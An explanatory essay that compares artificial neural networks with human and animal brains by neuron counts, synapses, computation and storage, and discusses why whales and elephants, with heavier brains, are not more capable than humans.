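# Neural networks larger than the human brain, and what brain size says about the limits of AI

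## How does the size of an artificial network compare with the size of a human brain?

An artificial neural network is a computer program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another along weighted connections, a design loosely based on the nervous system. These networks now write text, translate, recognise images and produce computer code, and they have generally become better at these tasks as their builders have made them larger. This raises the questions of whether someone could build a network several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) larger than a human brain, and whether it would be more capable than a person. Both questions require a definition of "larger", because brains and networks have no common unit of size.

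The brain's working cells are neurons, which receive signals from other neurons. When enough signals arrive close together, a neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike along a fibre to other cells. The junction where one neuron acts on another is called a synapse. The stronger the synapse, the further a spike crossing it pushes the receiving cell towards firing, though some synapses have the opposite effect and make firing less likely. Experience changes the strength of synapses, and most neuroscientists think these changes are a large part of learning and memory.

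A "neuron" in an artificial network is a calculation. It multiplies each number in a list of inputs by a weight, adds the products and puts the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The weights make up nearly all of the network's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers. The parameters start at random values, and training repeatedly nudges each one in the direction that reduces the network's errors on a set of examples. A language model trains on text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and learns to predict the next token from the ones before it. The finished model writes in the same way, producing one token per pass through the network.

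Writers who want a quick comparison match a network's parameters to a brain's synapses, because both set how strongly one unit acts on the next and both change with learning. *Hostages* (Mordecki, 2026), a mathematician's essay on what AI is doing to the profession, gives the brain 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and the largest networks 10^11 to 10^12 parameters. The figure for networks is already too low, since one openly published model has 2.8 × 10^12 parameters. By this convention, a brain-scale network has 10^14 to 10^15 parameters, and a network several orders of magnitude larger than a brain has 10^17 or more.

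### Four ways to measure size

Counting connections is a convention, and there are at least three other ways to compare size. One can count units, meaning neurons in the brain and artificial units in the network. One can compare how many arithmetic operations each system performs per second, or estimate how many a computer would need to do the brain's work. Or one can compare how much information each system holds, measured in bits, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice.

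Which of two networks is larger can easily depend on the measure. Counting units gives a unit with ten connections the same weight as one with ten thousand. Counting connections ignores how finely each one can vary and how often the system uses it. Operations per second depend on the hardware as much as on the network, so the same parameters can run faster on a different machine without any change in what the network has learned. Storage depends on the number of connections multiplied by the information in each, so a network with very coarse parameters can have many connections but need only modest storage.

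*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for Open Philanthropy, mentions the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich's simulation of a brain-sized network. His machine could do the arithmetic, given time, but storing the synaptic weights would have taken about 10,000 terabytes, more than he had. The program therefore had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

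### How many neurons and synapses does a brain have?

Until 2009 the accepted number of neurons in the human brain was 100 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, found no clear study behind that figure, which became common in the literature around 1991. Neurons are hard to count because they are much denser in some parts of the brain than in others, so counts from a few thin slices give a poor estimate for the whole brain.

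The isotropic fractionator, a method from Brazil, avoids this problem by destroying the tissue. Researchers cut the brain into regions and dissolve each one in detergent until only the cell nuclei remain. They stir the nuclei into a uniform suspension, count them in small samples under a microscope, use an antibody to identify the neuronal nuclei, and scale up the counts. In 2009 Suzana Herculano-Houzel's group reported an average of 86.1 billion neurons in the brains of four men who had died between the ages of 50 and 71. The rounded figure of 86 billion has since become one of the most cited numbers in neuroscience.

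Goriely, a mathematician at Oxford, objects to relying so heavily on a sample of four brains. He reconstructs the individual neuron counts from the published summary as 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. The usual 95% interval for a population average is the sample average plus or minus t × s/√n, where s is the sample's standard deviation (here 8.1 billion), n is its size, and t is a factor that is larger for smaller samples. For four brains t is 3.18, so the interval runs from about 73 to 99 billion. Roberto Lent's group later applied the same counting method to five women aged 71 to 84 and got an average of 67 billion, with an interval of about 61 to 73 billion, which barely touches the first.

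Goriely finds no good explanation. The men's brains were heavier, averaging 1,509 grams against the women's 1,291, and scaling the women's neuron count up in proportion brings it to 78.6 billion. But among the five women, heavier brains did not contain more neurons, and the second-lightest brain had the most. Sex, age and unnoticed differences in laboratory practice are all possible explanations, but he considers none of them established.

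Lent, whose laboratory had produced the lower number, replied in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). Lent defends the estimate but recommends caution in using it, stressing that research on human brains after death is difficult and that the results depend heavily on a marker that labels all neurons and nothing else. Christopher von Bartheld, another specialist in cell counting, also replied. According to the blog essay *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), he granted that it would be absurd to say every brain has exactly 86 billion neurons, since people vary, but held that rough ranges are still useful. Both replies are reasonable, but neither adds data from another brain to the nine already counted. The data support little more than a range of about 60 to 100 billion neurons.

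The cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, has been studied in a better sample. Castro-Fonseca, Morais and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of age and sex on the absolute cell numbers*, examined 43 people aged 25 to 87 and found about 10.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, which is nearly all of the cortex. Their count excluded the inner part of the temporal lobe. The number of neurons did not fall with age or differ overall between men and women. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives a higher usual figure of 16 billion and lists two further studies with averages of 16.5 and 21 billion. Within each study, some people had twice as many cortical neurons as others.

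Most neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. The dispute over the total number of neurons may really be about the number in the cerebellum. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) collects published counts. Among those from the isotropic fractionator period, the counts for the cortex are nearly the same (12.4 and 12.7 billion), while those for the cerebellum range from 54 to 69 billion.

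The gap between 67 and 86 billion neurons matters little for a comparison with machines, because it is a factor of 1.3, while the uncertainty about synapses is a factor of ten. Nobody has counted the synapses in a whole human brain. They are too small for an ordinary microscope and begin to decay soon after death. Researchers multiply the number of neurons by an average number of synapses per neuron, usually 1,000 to 10,000, which gives the 10^14 to 10^15 that Carlsmith adopts. Nowinski cites an estimate of 1.5 × 10^14 for the neocortex alone, which makes the low end of that range look a little too low. Nowinski also cites a study of small blocks of cortical tissue that found nearly 30,000 synapses per neuron. A full map exists for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Imaging a human brain with the technique used for the fruit fly would take an estimated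 17 million years.

### How much computing does one neuron do?

So far we have counted a neuron as one unit, which many neuroscientists would say understates what a neuron does. An artificial unit adds up its inputs once, whereas a cortical neuron receives its inputs along branching fibres called dendrites. Signals that arrive on the same branch within a few milliseconds of each other can reinforce one another before they reach the cell body. Much of this effect comes from NMDA receptors, whose response depends on the activity of neighbouring receptors.

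David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried to measure the difference in work first posted in 2019. They fed streams of input to a detailed simulation of a single large cell from the cortex, and trained artificial networks to predict its spikes millisecond by millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers, with roughly a thousand units, to imitate the cell well. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

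The result implies that 86 billion neurons are equivalent to something like 10^14 artificial units, but there are reasons not to take that figure at face value. The result measures how hard it is to imitate a neuron with units of a very different design, and a faithful imitation reproduces every quirk of the cell, including any that contribute nothing to thought. Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted expected that a model could summarise the behaviour of these receptor channels fairly simply or leave it out. An artificial unit also has an advantage over a neuron, because it outputs a graded number in one step, while a neuron, which can only fire or not fire, needs several spikes to convey a rate. If a neuron's extra complexity comes from its shape and chemistry, it adds computing to the brain without adding much that the brain can learn, so the number of synapses is still a sensible count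 of adjustable connections.

Carlsmith's main estimate of the brain's computing starts from the number of spikes that cross synapses each second. Neurons fire less often than older estimates assumed, perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, because spikes use a lot of energy. One calculation from 2003 found that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would carry 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second. If a program needs one FLOP (a single arithmetic operation on real numbers) per crossing, to add the strength of the synapse to the charge of the receiving cell, it would need 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP per second in total.

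More detailed models need more computation. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimates that it takes 40 FLOP just to model how a synapse's effect rises and fades over 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith takes into account such detail, as well as neuron firing and learning, and finds it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second is enough to match what the brain can do. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at less than 10%.

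These are estimates of a sufficient amount, and Carlsmith avoids calling any of them the brain's equivalent. He compares the problem to that of someone who wants to build a brick bridge and has only a steel one to study. That person can work out how many bricks would be enough, but the steel bridge isn't equivalent to any particular number of bricks.

Computers caught up with the human brain in operations per second some time ago. In 2020, an Nvidia V100 chip, which cost about $10,000, performed around 10^14 FLOP per second, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performed 4 × 10^17. But GPT-3, the best-known language model of that year, had 175 billion parameters, fewer than one for every 500 synapses in the brain.

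### A network with published dimensions

The sizes of many leading models are secret, but the Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 openly in 2026, and the model card, *Kimi K3*, lists its dimensions. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for any one token, because it is a mixture of experts.

An ordinary, "dense" network uses every parameter to process each token. Each parameter requires about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so the computation grows with the network. A mixture of experts splits most layers into many small networks, called experts. For each token, a small router scores every expert and sends the token only to those with the highest scores. K3 has 93 layers, and all but one contain 896 experts, of which the router selects 16 per token. Two further experts in each of these layers process every token.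 The network can therefore store a great deal while using only as much computation per token as a much smaller one. The 104 billion parameters that K3 uses for each token are called its active parameters.

The model card also gives the figures needed to count K3's units. Each expert has 3,072 internal units, so 92 layers of 896 experts contain about 250 million, or one for every 340 human neurons. Each unit computes two weighted sums of a list of 3,584 numbers and then contributes to every number in an output list of the same length, so it has 3 × 3,584, or about 10,750, parameters. Multiplying the units by the parameters per unit gives 2.7 trillion of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, which suggests that the arithmetic is right. A human neuron is usually estimated to have between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses. K3's units therefore have at least as many connections as neurons do, and the network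 is smaller than a brain because it has far fewer units.

### How large are the secret models?

K3 may not be the largest network in use, and outsiders have tried to estimate the sizes of closed models indirectly. The common approach infers a model's size from its price, its speed and the cost of hardware, with an error of a factor of two or more. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) instead estimates a model's size from how many obscure questions it answers correctly.

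The reasoning is that a network must store facts it cannot deduce, such as the year a particular sports club was founded. If the year could be any of about 500, the answer takes around 9 bits, and a network that produces it reliably must hold those bits in its parameters. Better training can improve a small network's reasoning, but it cannot reduce the space needed to store a random date. Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, many of them about founding years and the research fields of little-known computer scientists, and tested 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of size, by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase. The same line can be used to estimate a closed model's size from its score.

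The slope is so shallow that five extra points of accuracy double the estimated size. The top of the line, where the interesting closed models fall, rests on only two models of known size above a trillion parameters. The method also underestimates the size of models trained to decline when unsure.

The first version of the paper, in April 2026, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had about 9.7 trillion parameters, and the number circulated widely. Two researchers then re-ran the released code and published a critique. Li's scoring deducted marks for wrong answers but raised any negative tier score to zero, although the paper stated that it did not. Small models often guess wrongly on hard questions, so this raised their scores, which flattened the line relating score to size and inflated every estimate beyond the line's end. The critics also flagged 131 questions, nearly one in ten, as ambiguous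 or wrong; some asked about a researcher who shares a name with several others. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, but the critics warned against trusting that number too.

Li has since revised the paper, dropping the deduction for wrong answers and removing 89 faulty questions. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is now 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Over a few months, much the same answers have led to estimates of 9.7, 1.5 and 4.7 trillion for this model, and nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it is larger or smaller than K3. The method does support the coarser conclusion that the closed models in Li's list are probably all well below 10^14. The top of GPT-5.5's range is less than a sixth of that, and no other closed model in the list has a range that reaches 20 trillion.

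Two of Li's other findings held up when the critics tested them. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predict accuracy on obscure facts better than active parameters do, as one would expect if the facts are spread across all the experts. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because the active counts in the sample are all rather similar. The second finding is that, at a given size, models from 2026 answer no more questions about obscure facts than models from 2023, while scores on reasoning tests have risen steeply. The number of parameters thus limits how much a network can store much more tightly than it limits how well the network reasons.

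### The comparison in numbers

To compare storage, we need to know how much information each parameter and each synapse can hold. For parameters, Li uses two measurements. Allen-Zhu and Li found that networks trained on invented facts store about 2 bits per parameter, and Morris and colleagues (2025) measured about 3.6 for GPT-style models. At 3.6 bits per parameter, K3 could hold about 10^13 bits, or 1.3 terabytes. It cannot hold much more, because Moonshot stores most of the weights with 4 bits each.

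Estimates of how much information a synapse stores vary more. Carlsmith cites Bartol and colleagues (2015), who put the minimum at 4.7 bits, or about 26 distinguishable strengths. Other estimates he surveys are 3 to 5 bits, about 1 bit, and as little as 0.25 bits. The brain's synapses would then hold between 2.5 × 10^13 bits (10^14 synapses at 0.25 bits each) and 5 × 10^15 bits (10^15 synapses at 5 bits each), or roughly 3 to 600 terabytes.

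The table compares the brain with K3. The operations row assumes that K3 writes 50 tokens per second for a single user and performs two operations per active parameter for each token.

| Measure | Human brain | Kimi K3 | Brain ÷ K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | about 86 billion neurons | about 250 million | about 340 |
| Connections, total | 10^14 to 10^15 synapses | 2.8 trillion parameters | 36 to 360 |
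| Connections, K3's active ones only | 10^14 to 10^15 synapses | 104 billion parameters | 960 to 9,600 |
| Operations per second | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP | about 10^13 FLOP | 1 to 10,000 |
| Stored information | 2.5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 bits | about 10^13 bits | 2.5 to 500 |

K3 is about the same size as the brain or thousands of times smaller, depending on the row of the table. It has about 1/36 as many total connections as the lower estimate for the brain. A network of 10^17 parameters would be about 36,000 times as large as K3.

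The row for active parameters overstates the brain's size relative to K3, because it compares only the part of K3 that works on one token with every synapse in the brain, and most synapses are idle at any moment. At 50 tokens per second, K3 spends 20 milliseconds on each token. At Carlsmith's firing rates, between 2 × 10^11 and 2 × 10^13 spikes cross synapses in a human brain in that time. That is 2 to 200 times K3's 104 billion active parameters, well below the row's ratio of 960.

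The storage row mixes different kinds of bits. The 4.7 bits from Bartol and colleagues describe how finely synapses differ in strength, while the 3.6 bits from Morris and colleagues describe how much a network can memorise. A synapse could take any of 26 strengths and still contribute much less than 4.7 bits of usable memory, because many memories share the same synapses and interfere with one another. Carlsmith notes that theoretical models of memory in brain-like networks give slightly under 1 bit per synapse. That figure is probably more comparable to the 3.6 bits, and it would put the brain's storage at 10 to 100 times K3's.

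Wiring complicates the comparison in the other direction. K3's design fixes its pattern of connections, so only the connection strengths store what the network has learned. In a brain, experience partly determines which neurons connect, so the pattern of connections may also store information. Nowinski calculates that listing the two ends of every synapse would take 14 bytes per synapse, or 0.6 to 6 petabytes for 86 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. That is one to ten times the top of the range in the table. Most of this information is very unlikely to be memory, because the list would include connections formed by chance during growth as well as any shaped by learning, but nobody knows what fraction is.

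The counts also don't distinguish what the connections are for. Much of a brain controls the body. The African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human, and *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found 97.5% of them in the cerebellum. K3 has no limbs to control and uses its parameters for text, images and video.

The largest unknown is how many parameters are equivalent to one synapse. The usual one-to-one ratio is only a convenience. If one parameter were equivalent to 36 synapses, K3 would already be brain-scale by the lower estimate. If it took ten parameters to match one synapse, K3 would be at most 1/360 of brain scale. Determining the ratio would require evidence about what systems of a known size can do, because more careful counts of neurons or parameters can't establish it.

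## Why are whales and elephants, with larger brains, not more capable than humans?

Several mammals have much heavier brains than humans. A human brain weighs roughly 1.4 kilograms, an African elephant's about 4.6 and a blue whale's about 6.8. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, a review of brain evolution, gives a figure of 9.2 kilograms for the sperm whale. Elephants cooperate and recognise themselves in mirrors, and captive dolphins can learn to use symbols, but no whale or elephant has done anything comparable to human science or engineering.

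Counts of brain cells suggest that whales and elephants are not more capable than humans because their cortex, though heavier than ours, probably contains far fewer neurons. For a long time, the usual explanation was that large bodies need large brains to run them, which leaves little for thinking.

### Correcting for body size

Among mammals, brain mass rises with body mass, but more slowly. Biologists have usually described the relationship with a power law, brain mass = a × (body mass)^b. In some theories b is about 2/3, because a body's surface grows as the two-thirds power of its volume. In others it is 3/4, based on the energy the brain uses. If b is 2/3, an animal 1,000 times heavier than another has a brain only 100 times heavier. Large animals therefore have heavy brains that make up a small share of their body mass.

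In 1973 Harry Jerison turned this line into a score, the encephalization quotient (EQ), which is an animal's actual brain mass divided by the mass expected for its body size. In his version, with both masses in grams, EQ = brain mass ÷ (0.12 × body mass^(2/3)). *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans* describes the reasoning that a body of a given mass needs a certain mass of brain for routine physiological work, and that any brain beyond this is extra capacity for processing information. A 65-kilogram person has an expected brain mass of 194 grams, so an actual mass of 1,400 grams gives an EQ of 7.2. A minke whale of average weight, 6.76 tonnes, has an expected brain mass of about 4,300 grams and an actual mass of about 2,700, which gives an EQ of 0.6.

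EQ puts humans first by a wide margin, which is much of its appeal. Some dolphins score above 4 and chimpanzees between 2.2 and 2.5. Further down, the ranking stops making sense. *Modified formulas for calculation of encephalization*, a paper on dogs, puts the gorilla (1.4 to 1.7) level with the fox (1.6). Herculano-Houzel and colleagues point out that the African elephant, at 1.3, scores about the same as a walrus, a camel or a squirrel, and that capuchin monkeys outscore great apes, whose behaviour is more flexible. EQ also falls when an animal gains weight, so a person who goes from 65 to 85 kilograms loses a sixth of their EQ even though their brain stays the same size.

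The straight line used to calculate EQ also sets the expected brain mass of a whale or an elephant too high, which makes its EQ too low. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, fitted the brain and body masses of 1,504 mammal species and found that the relationship curves even on logarithmic axes. The slope is about 44% lower for the largest mammals than for the smallest. A single curve for all mammals fitted the data better than straight lines with a different slope for each order. *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* (2025) notes that birds show a similar curve. Nobody knows why the relationship curves. The curve remained when Venditti and colleagues added metabolic rate to their model, and when they separately added a measure of how efficiently the brain's parts connect.

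Correcting the curve would raise the scores of whales and elephants, but it would not fix EQ's basic weakness, which is that a ratio of two masses does not measure what is in the brain tissue.

### The brain–body plot in a talk about AI

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, showed the same plot in December 2024 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. He had just argued that pretraining, which means training ever larger networks on ever more text, would end because there is only one internet to learn from. The essay *an observation on self play* describes his slide as showing most animals along one straight line and the hominids, the group that includes human ancestors, along a steeper one. According to a transcript in the blog post *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?*, he called this "an example of biology figuring out some kind of different scaling". Maginative's *Ilya Sutskever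 Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods* reported his conclusion that AI might also need to find a new way to scale.

Venditti and colleagues estimate that relative brain mass changed 23 times faster on the branch leading to humans than is typical for mammals, at the end of a trend among primates that had lasted more than 55 million years. This faster change only means that brains grew much faster than bodies. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, the volume of the braincase rose from about 413 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus afarensis* to 1,350 in modern humans, while bodies grew much less. The evidence on whether the larger brain was also built differently comes from counting cells.

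### What a heavier brain is made of

The isotropic fractionator, a method of dissolving brain tissue and counting the loose nuclei, made it practical to compare many species. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her collaborators have applied it to more than 200 vertebrates. A mammal brain with ten times as many neurons weighs more than ten times as much, because its neurons are larger on average. How much more it weighs depends on the group of animals.

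In mammals other than primates, brain mass grows as the number of neurons to the power 1.29, so a brain with ten times the neurons has about 19.5 times the mass (10^1.29). In primates the exponent is 1.13, and ten times the neurons means about 13.5 times the mass. Mass grows faster than the number of neurons because the neurons, including their branches and fibres, get larger on average and so lie further apart. The other cells, mostly supporting cells called glia, have nearly the same density in every mammal studied.

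The difference between primates and non-primates is much greater in the cerebral cortex. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) reports that cortical mass scales with the number of cortical neurons raised to the power of 1.58 in non-primates and 1.09 in primates. Ten times as many cortical neurons therefore require about 38 times the cortical mass in non-primates and 12 times in primates. A hundred times as many require about 1,400 times the mass in non-primates and 150 times in primates. This hardly matters among small animals, but in brains of a kilogram or more, it gives primates a large advantage in the number of cortical neurons.

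Herculano-Houzel concludes that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. The primate formula predicts that a brain with 86 billion neurons should weigh about 1.6 kilograms, and the four men's brains used to get that count averaged 1.5 kilograms. A non-primate mammal with as many neurons would need a brain of at least 6 kilograms. On this view, human ancestors kept the primate relationship between neuron count and brain size even as their brains grew larger relative to their bodies. If that is right, Sutskever's slide is weak support for his analogy, because its steep line came from scaling up an existing design.

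The primate rule fits the human cortex less closely. It predicts 24.5 billion cortical neurons, but the usual count is about 16 billion (published averages range from 10 to 21 billion). So the human cortex has, if anything, fewer neurons than expected for a primate cortex of its size. This is consistent with the claim that humans have no special way of packing neurons, but it makes "scaled-up primate" an approximate description.

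### The elephant

The African elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, so the total number of neurons cannot explain why humans are more capable. However, nearly all of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum. Its cortex weighs 2.8 kilograms, more than twice as much as a human's, but has only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third of the human number.

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found 3,661 neurons per milligram of the elephant's cortical grey matter, where most cortical neurons lie, compared with 21,450 in humans and a number that can exceed 120,000 in mice. They infer that the elephant's cortical neurons, including their branches, are 10 to 40 times larger than those of other mammals. The elephant's hippocampus, a structure important for memory, is slightly larger than a human's, but the elephant's hippocampus and neighbouring amygdala together have about 65 million neurons,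 compared with about 250 million in humans.

The count came from doubling the number of neurons found in the right half of one male elephant's brain. A single animal may be unusual, but another method gives a similar answer. In 1987 the anatomist Herbert Haug measured neuron density in thin slices of elephant cortex, and his figures imply 7 to 8 billion neurons, still about half the human number.

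The table sets the elephant and the minke whale beside some smaller-brained mammals, all counted with the isotropic fractionator.

| Animal | Brain mass | Cortical neurons | Cortical neurons per gram of brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 5.6 billion | 1.2 million |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion | 1.2 million |
| Human | about 1,460 g | about 16 billion | 11 million |
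| Giraffe | 700 g | 1.7 billion | 2.4 million |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6 to 7 billion | 13 to 16 million |
| Baboon | 152 g | 2.9 billion | 19 million |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 g | 1.7 billion | 18 million |

The baboon has nearly as many cortical neurons as the minke whale in a brain about one-eighteenth the mass.

### The dispute over whales

The whale figure in that table is much less certain than the elephant figure. Until 2025, the only whole-cortex counts for whales and their relatives came from stereology, a method that estimates the number of cells from small samples of intact tissue. Researchers cut the cortex into sections, place small counting frames at evenly spaced positions from a random start, count the cells inside the frames to get a density, and multiply by the volume of the cortex. In 2007, Nina Eriksen and Bente Pakkenberg used this method to estimate that the minke whale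 has 12.8 billion cortical neurons. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) reported an average of 37.2 billion in ten long-finned pilot whales, which are large dolphins. That is almost twice the human number by the same method.

In a paper published the same year, *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues (2014) counted neurons in artiodactyls, the even-toed hoofed mammals that are the closest living relatives of whales. They predicted that a pilot whale's cortex would contain only about 3 billion neurons if the number of neurons scales with brain size in whales as it does in artiodactyls.

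Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues tested the prediction on a minke whale caught by Icelandic whalers. They used the isotropic fractionator to count neurons in the right half of its brain, with the cortex divided into 148 blocks. The whole brain came to 57.5 billion neurons, of which 3.2 billion were in the cortex. For a cortex of that mass, the rule for non-primates had predicted 3.4 billion neurons and the rule for primates 35.9 billion. Using the artiodactyl rule, they estimate about 5 billion cortical neurons for the fin, blue and killer whales, and about 6 billion for the sperm whale, which has the largest brain of any animal. Nobody has counted the neurons of fin, blue or killer whales in this way.

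Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues blame the older figures on undersampling. Eriksen and Pakkenberg had examined 12 or 13 sections out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, so each neuron they counted stood for about 60 million others. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues calculate that the average counting frame contained less than one neuron. They also found that neuron density varied almost fourfold across the whale's cortex, so a few tiny samples could easily misrepresent the whole.

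The pilot whale figure rests on similarly few cells, an average of 198 neurons per animal. Still, undersampling is an unsatisfying explanation for an error this large. Randomly placed frames should produce underestimates about as often as overestimates, yet the estimates for all ten pilot whales were between 29 and 46 billion. If the true number were 3 billion, the same frames should have contained about 16 neurons per animal. Variation across the cortex is also too small to explain the error. The densest block of the minke's grey matter had 4,510 neurons per milligram and the average was 2,367, so sampling only the densest block would have led to an overestimate of less than a factor of two. Density varies more between the layers of the cortex, and missing the thick, sparse outer layer would inflate a count, but Mortensen and colleagues report counting through all the layers.

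Sparse sampling also works well enough on human brains. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014) describes counts of four human brains, excluding the cerebellum, that averaged 317 neurons in 603 frames, or about half a neuron per frame. The estimated totals were 16 to 24 billion neurons, close to those from the isotropic fractionator. The two methods differ by a factor of four to twelve in whales, but whatever causes that difference has little effect in humans.

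The stereologists defended the high counts before the minke study. Mortensen and colleagues studied ten animals and calculated a sampling error of about 8% for each estimate. They also argue that 37 billion is not an outlier, because the pilot whale has slightly fewer cortical neurons than its brain mass would predict among mammals counted by stereology. They accept that the number of cortical neurons therefore cannot explain why humans are more capable than whales. Walløe and colleagues agree that the isotropic fractionator gives reliable totals if the stain identifies the cells correctly.

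That condition matters a great deal in a whale. The minke's cortex contained about 137 billion cells of all kinds, and the antibody marked 2% of them as neurons. The older count would be right only if 9% were neurons. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues are reassured that their number of non-neuronal cells is close to the earlier one, but this check is too coarse to help, since moving 9.6 billion cells from one category to the other would change the non-neuronal total by only 7%. On the other hand, the antibody successfully marked 54 billion neurons in the same animal's cerebellum.

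The lower count still seems more likely to be right, at least roughly. Kazu and colleagues made their prediction before anyone had dissolved a whale's brain, and it held up well. The elephant shows that a very large non-primate cortex can have neurons this sparse, and the two approaches agree on the elephant to within a factor of 1.5. An old direct count in the fin whale found 6,500 to 7,000 neurons per milligram, which would give the minke about 7 or 8 billion neurons. That is between the two modern estimates and far below the human count.

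However, the new study used only half of one minke whale's brain. Individuals of a species might differ by 20% to 50%, which is too little to close the gap, but the scaling rules have larger exceptions. The raccoon has twice the expected number of neurons, and the one brown bear studied had a quarter of the expected number in its cortex. A minke would have fewer cortical neurons than a person even if it had 12.8 billion. The pilot whale is the real threat to the argument, and it has not yet been studied this way. The researchers kept the left half of the minke's brain for work on intact tissue, so a stereological count of the same animal should be possible.

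### Small brains with many neurons

Birds have much smaller brains than whales, yet some use tools and recognise themselves in mirrors. Mortensen and colleagues (2014) cited these abilities as evidence that neuron numbers don't determine ability, because they believed, from unpublished data, that birds had far fewer neurons than mammals. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz et al., 2016) used the isotropic fractionator to count neurons in 28 bird species and showed that this belief was wrong for the cleverest ones. Parrots and songbirds had on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass.

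Birds have no layered cortex like a mammal's, but they have a corresponding region, the pallium. A blue-and-yellow macaw's brain weighs about 21 grams and has about 1.9 billion neurons in the pallium, slightly more than a rhesus monkey has in its cortex. That is around 90 million of these neurons per gram of brain, more than 70 times the minke whale's figure. A raven's brain weighs 14 grams and has about 1.2 billion neurons in the pallium.

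These counts remove an objection to the idea that neuron numbers matter, but it is harder to tell whether neuron numbers predict ability across species. The counts also show that brain mass is a poor guide to the number of neurons. If the low whale count is correct, a macaw has more than half as many neurons in its pallium as a minke whale has in its cortex, though the macaw's brain has less than a hundredth of the mass.

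### What the rest of a large brain may do

Large animals tend to have large neurons, so their brains hold fewer neurons than their mass suggests. This is a large part of why whales and elephants are not more capable than humans. The little evidence available suggests that larger neurons do not make up for this by each doing more work. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cite comparisons in which the minke whale's cortical neurons had shorter, less branched dendrites than the giraffe's, and fewer of the spines on which many synapses sit, although the giraffe's brain has only a quarter of the mass.

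Most of the remaining neurons are in the cerebellum. Most mammals, including humans, have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, but the minke whale has 17 and the African elephant 45. The two structures work together in both thinking and movement, and Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that this is why their neuron counts usually rise together. They propose that the elephant's surplus of nearly 230 billion neurons handles signals that reach the cerebellum from outside the cortex, particularly from the body.

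Herculano-Houzel and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the elephant's extra cerebellar neurons is its trunk, which has no bones or joints, can bend anywhere along its length and has a very sensitive tip. Another possible explanation is that elephants communicate with infrasound, calls too low for people to hear. Other animals with unusual vocal systems also have relatively large cerebellums. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues thought this less likely because they found that echolocating bats have an ordinary cerebellum and an unusually small cortex, which makes the cerebellum relatively large. The trunk can't explain why the minke whale has a surplus of about 40 billion cerebellar neurons. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suggest the whale's low-frequency calls or the sounds it may use in navigation, but they caution that the bat findings may count against this. All these explanations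 are inferred from anatomy, and nobody has recorded what the extra neurons do.

An elephant's extra cerebellar neurons may matter less than we would expect from their number. Most cerebellar neurons are tiny granule cells. A commenter on the forum essay *Are big brains for processing sensory input?* notes that each granule cell has only three or four synapses for incoming signals, while a typical cortical neuron has thousands. We therefore can't judge how many connections an elephant has from its larger number of neurons.

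The essay proposes that larger animals have larger brains because they take in more sensory information. The idea is a natural one, but the author is speculating and admits to having confused the cerebrum with the cerebellum. Cell counts from pilot whales provide some evidence about it. These whales navigate by echoes, yet their main areas for hearing and vision had nearly equal numbers of neurons and together made up about 13% of the cortex by volume. Mortensen and colleagues therefore doubt that echolocation explains the size of the cortex. Their measurement is rough because they had to copy the boundaries of both areas from maps of other species, mainly the bottlenose dolphin. It also leaves out any later processing of sound elsewhere in the cortex.

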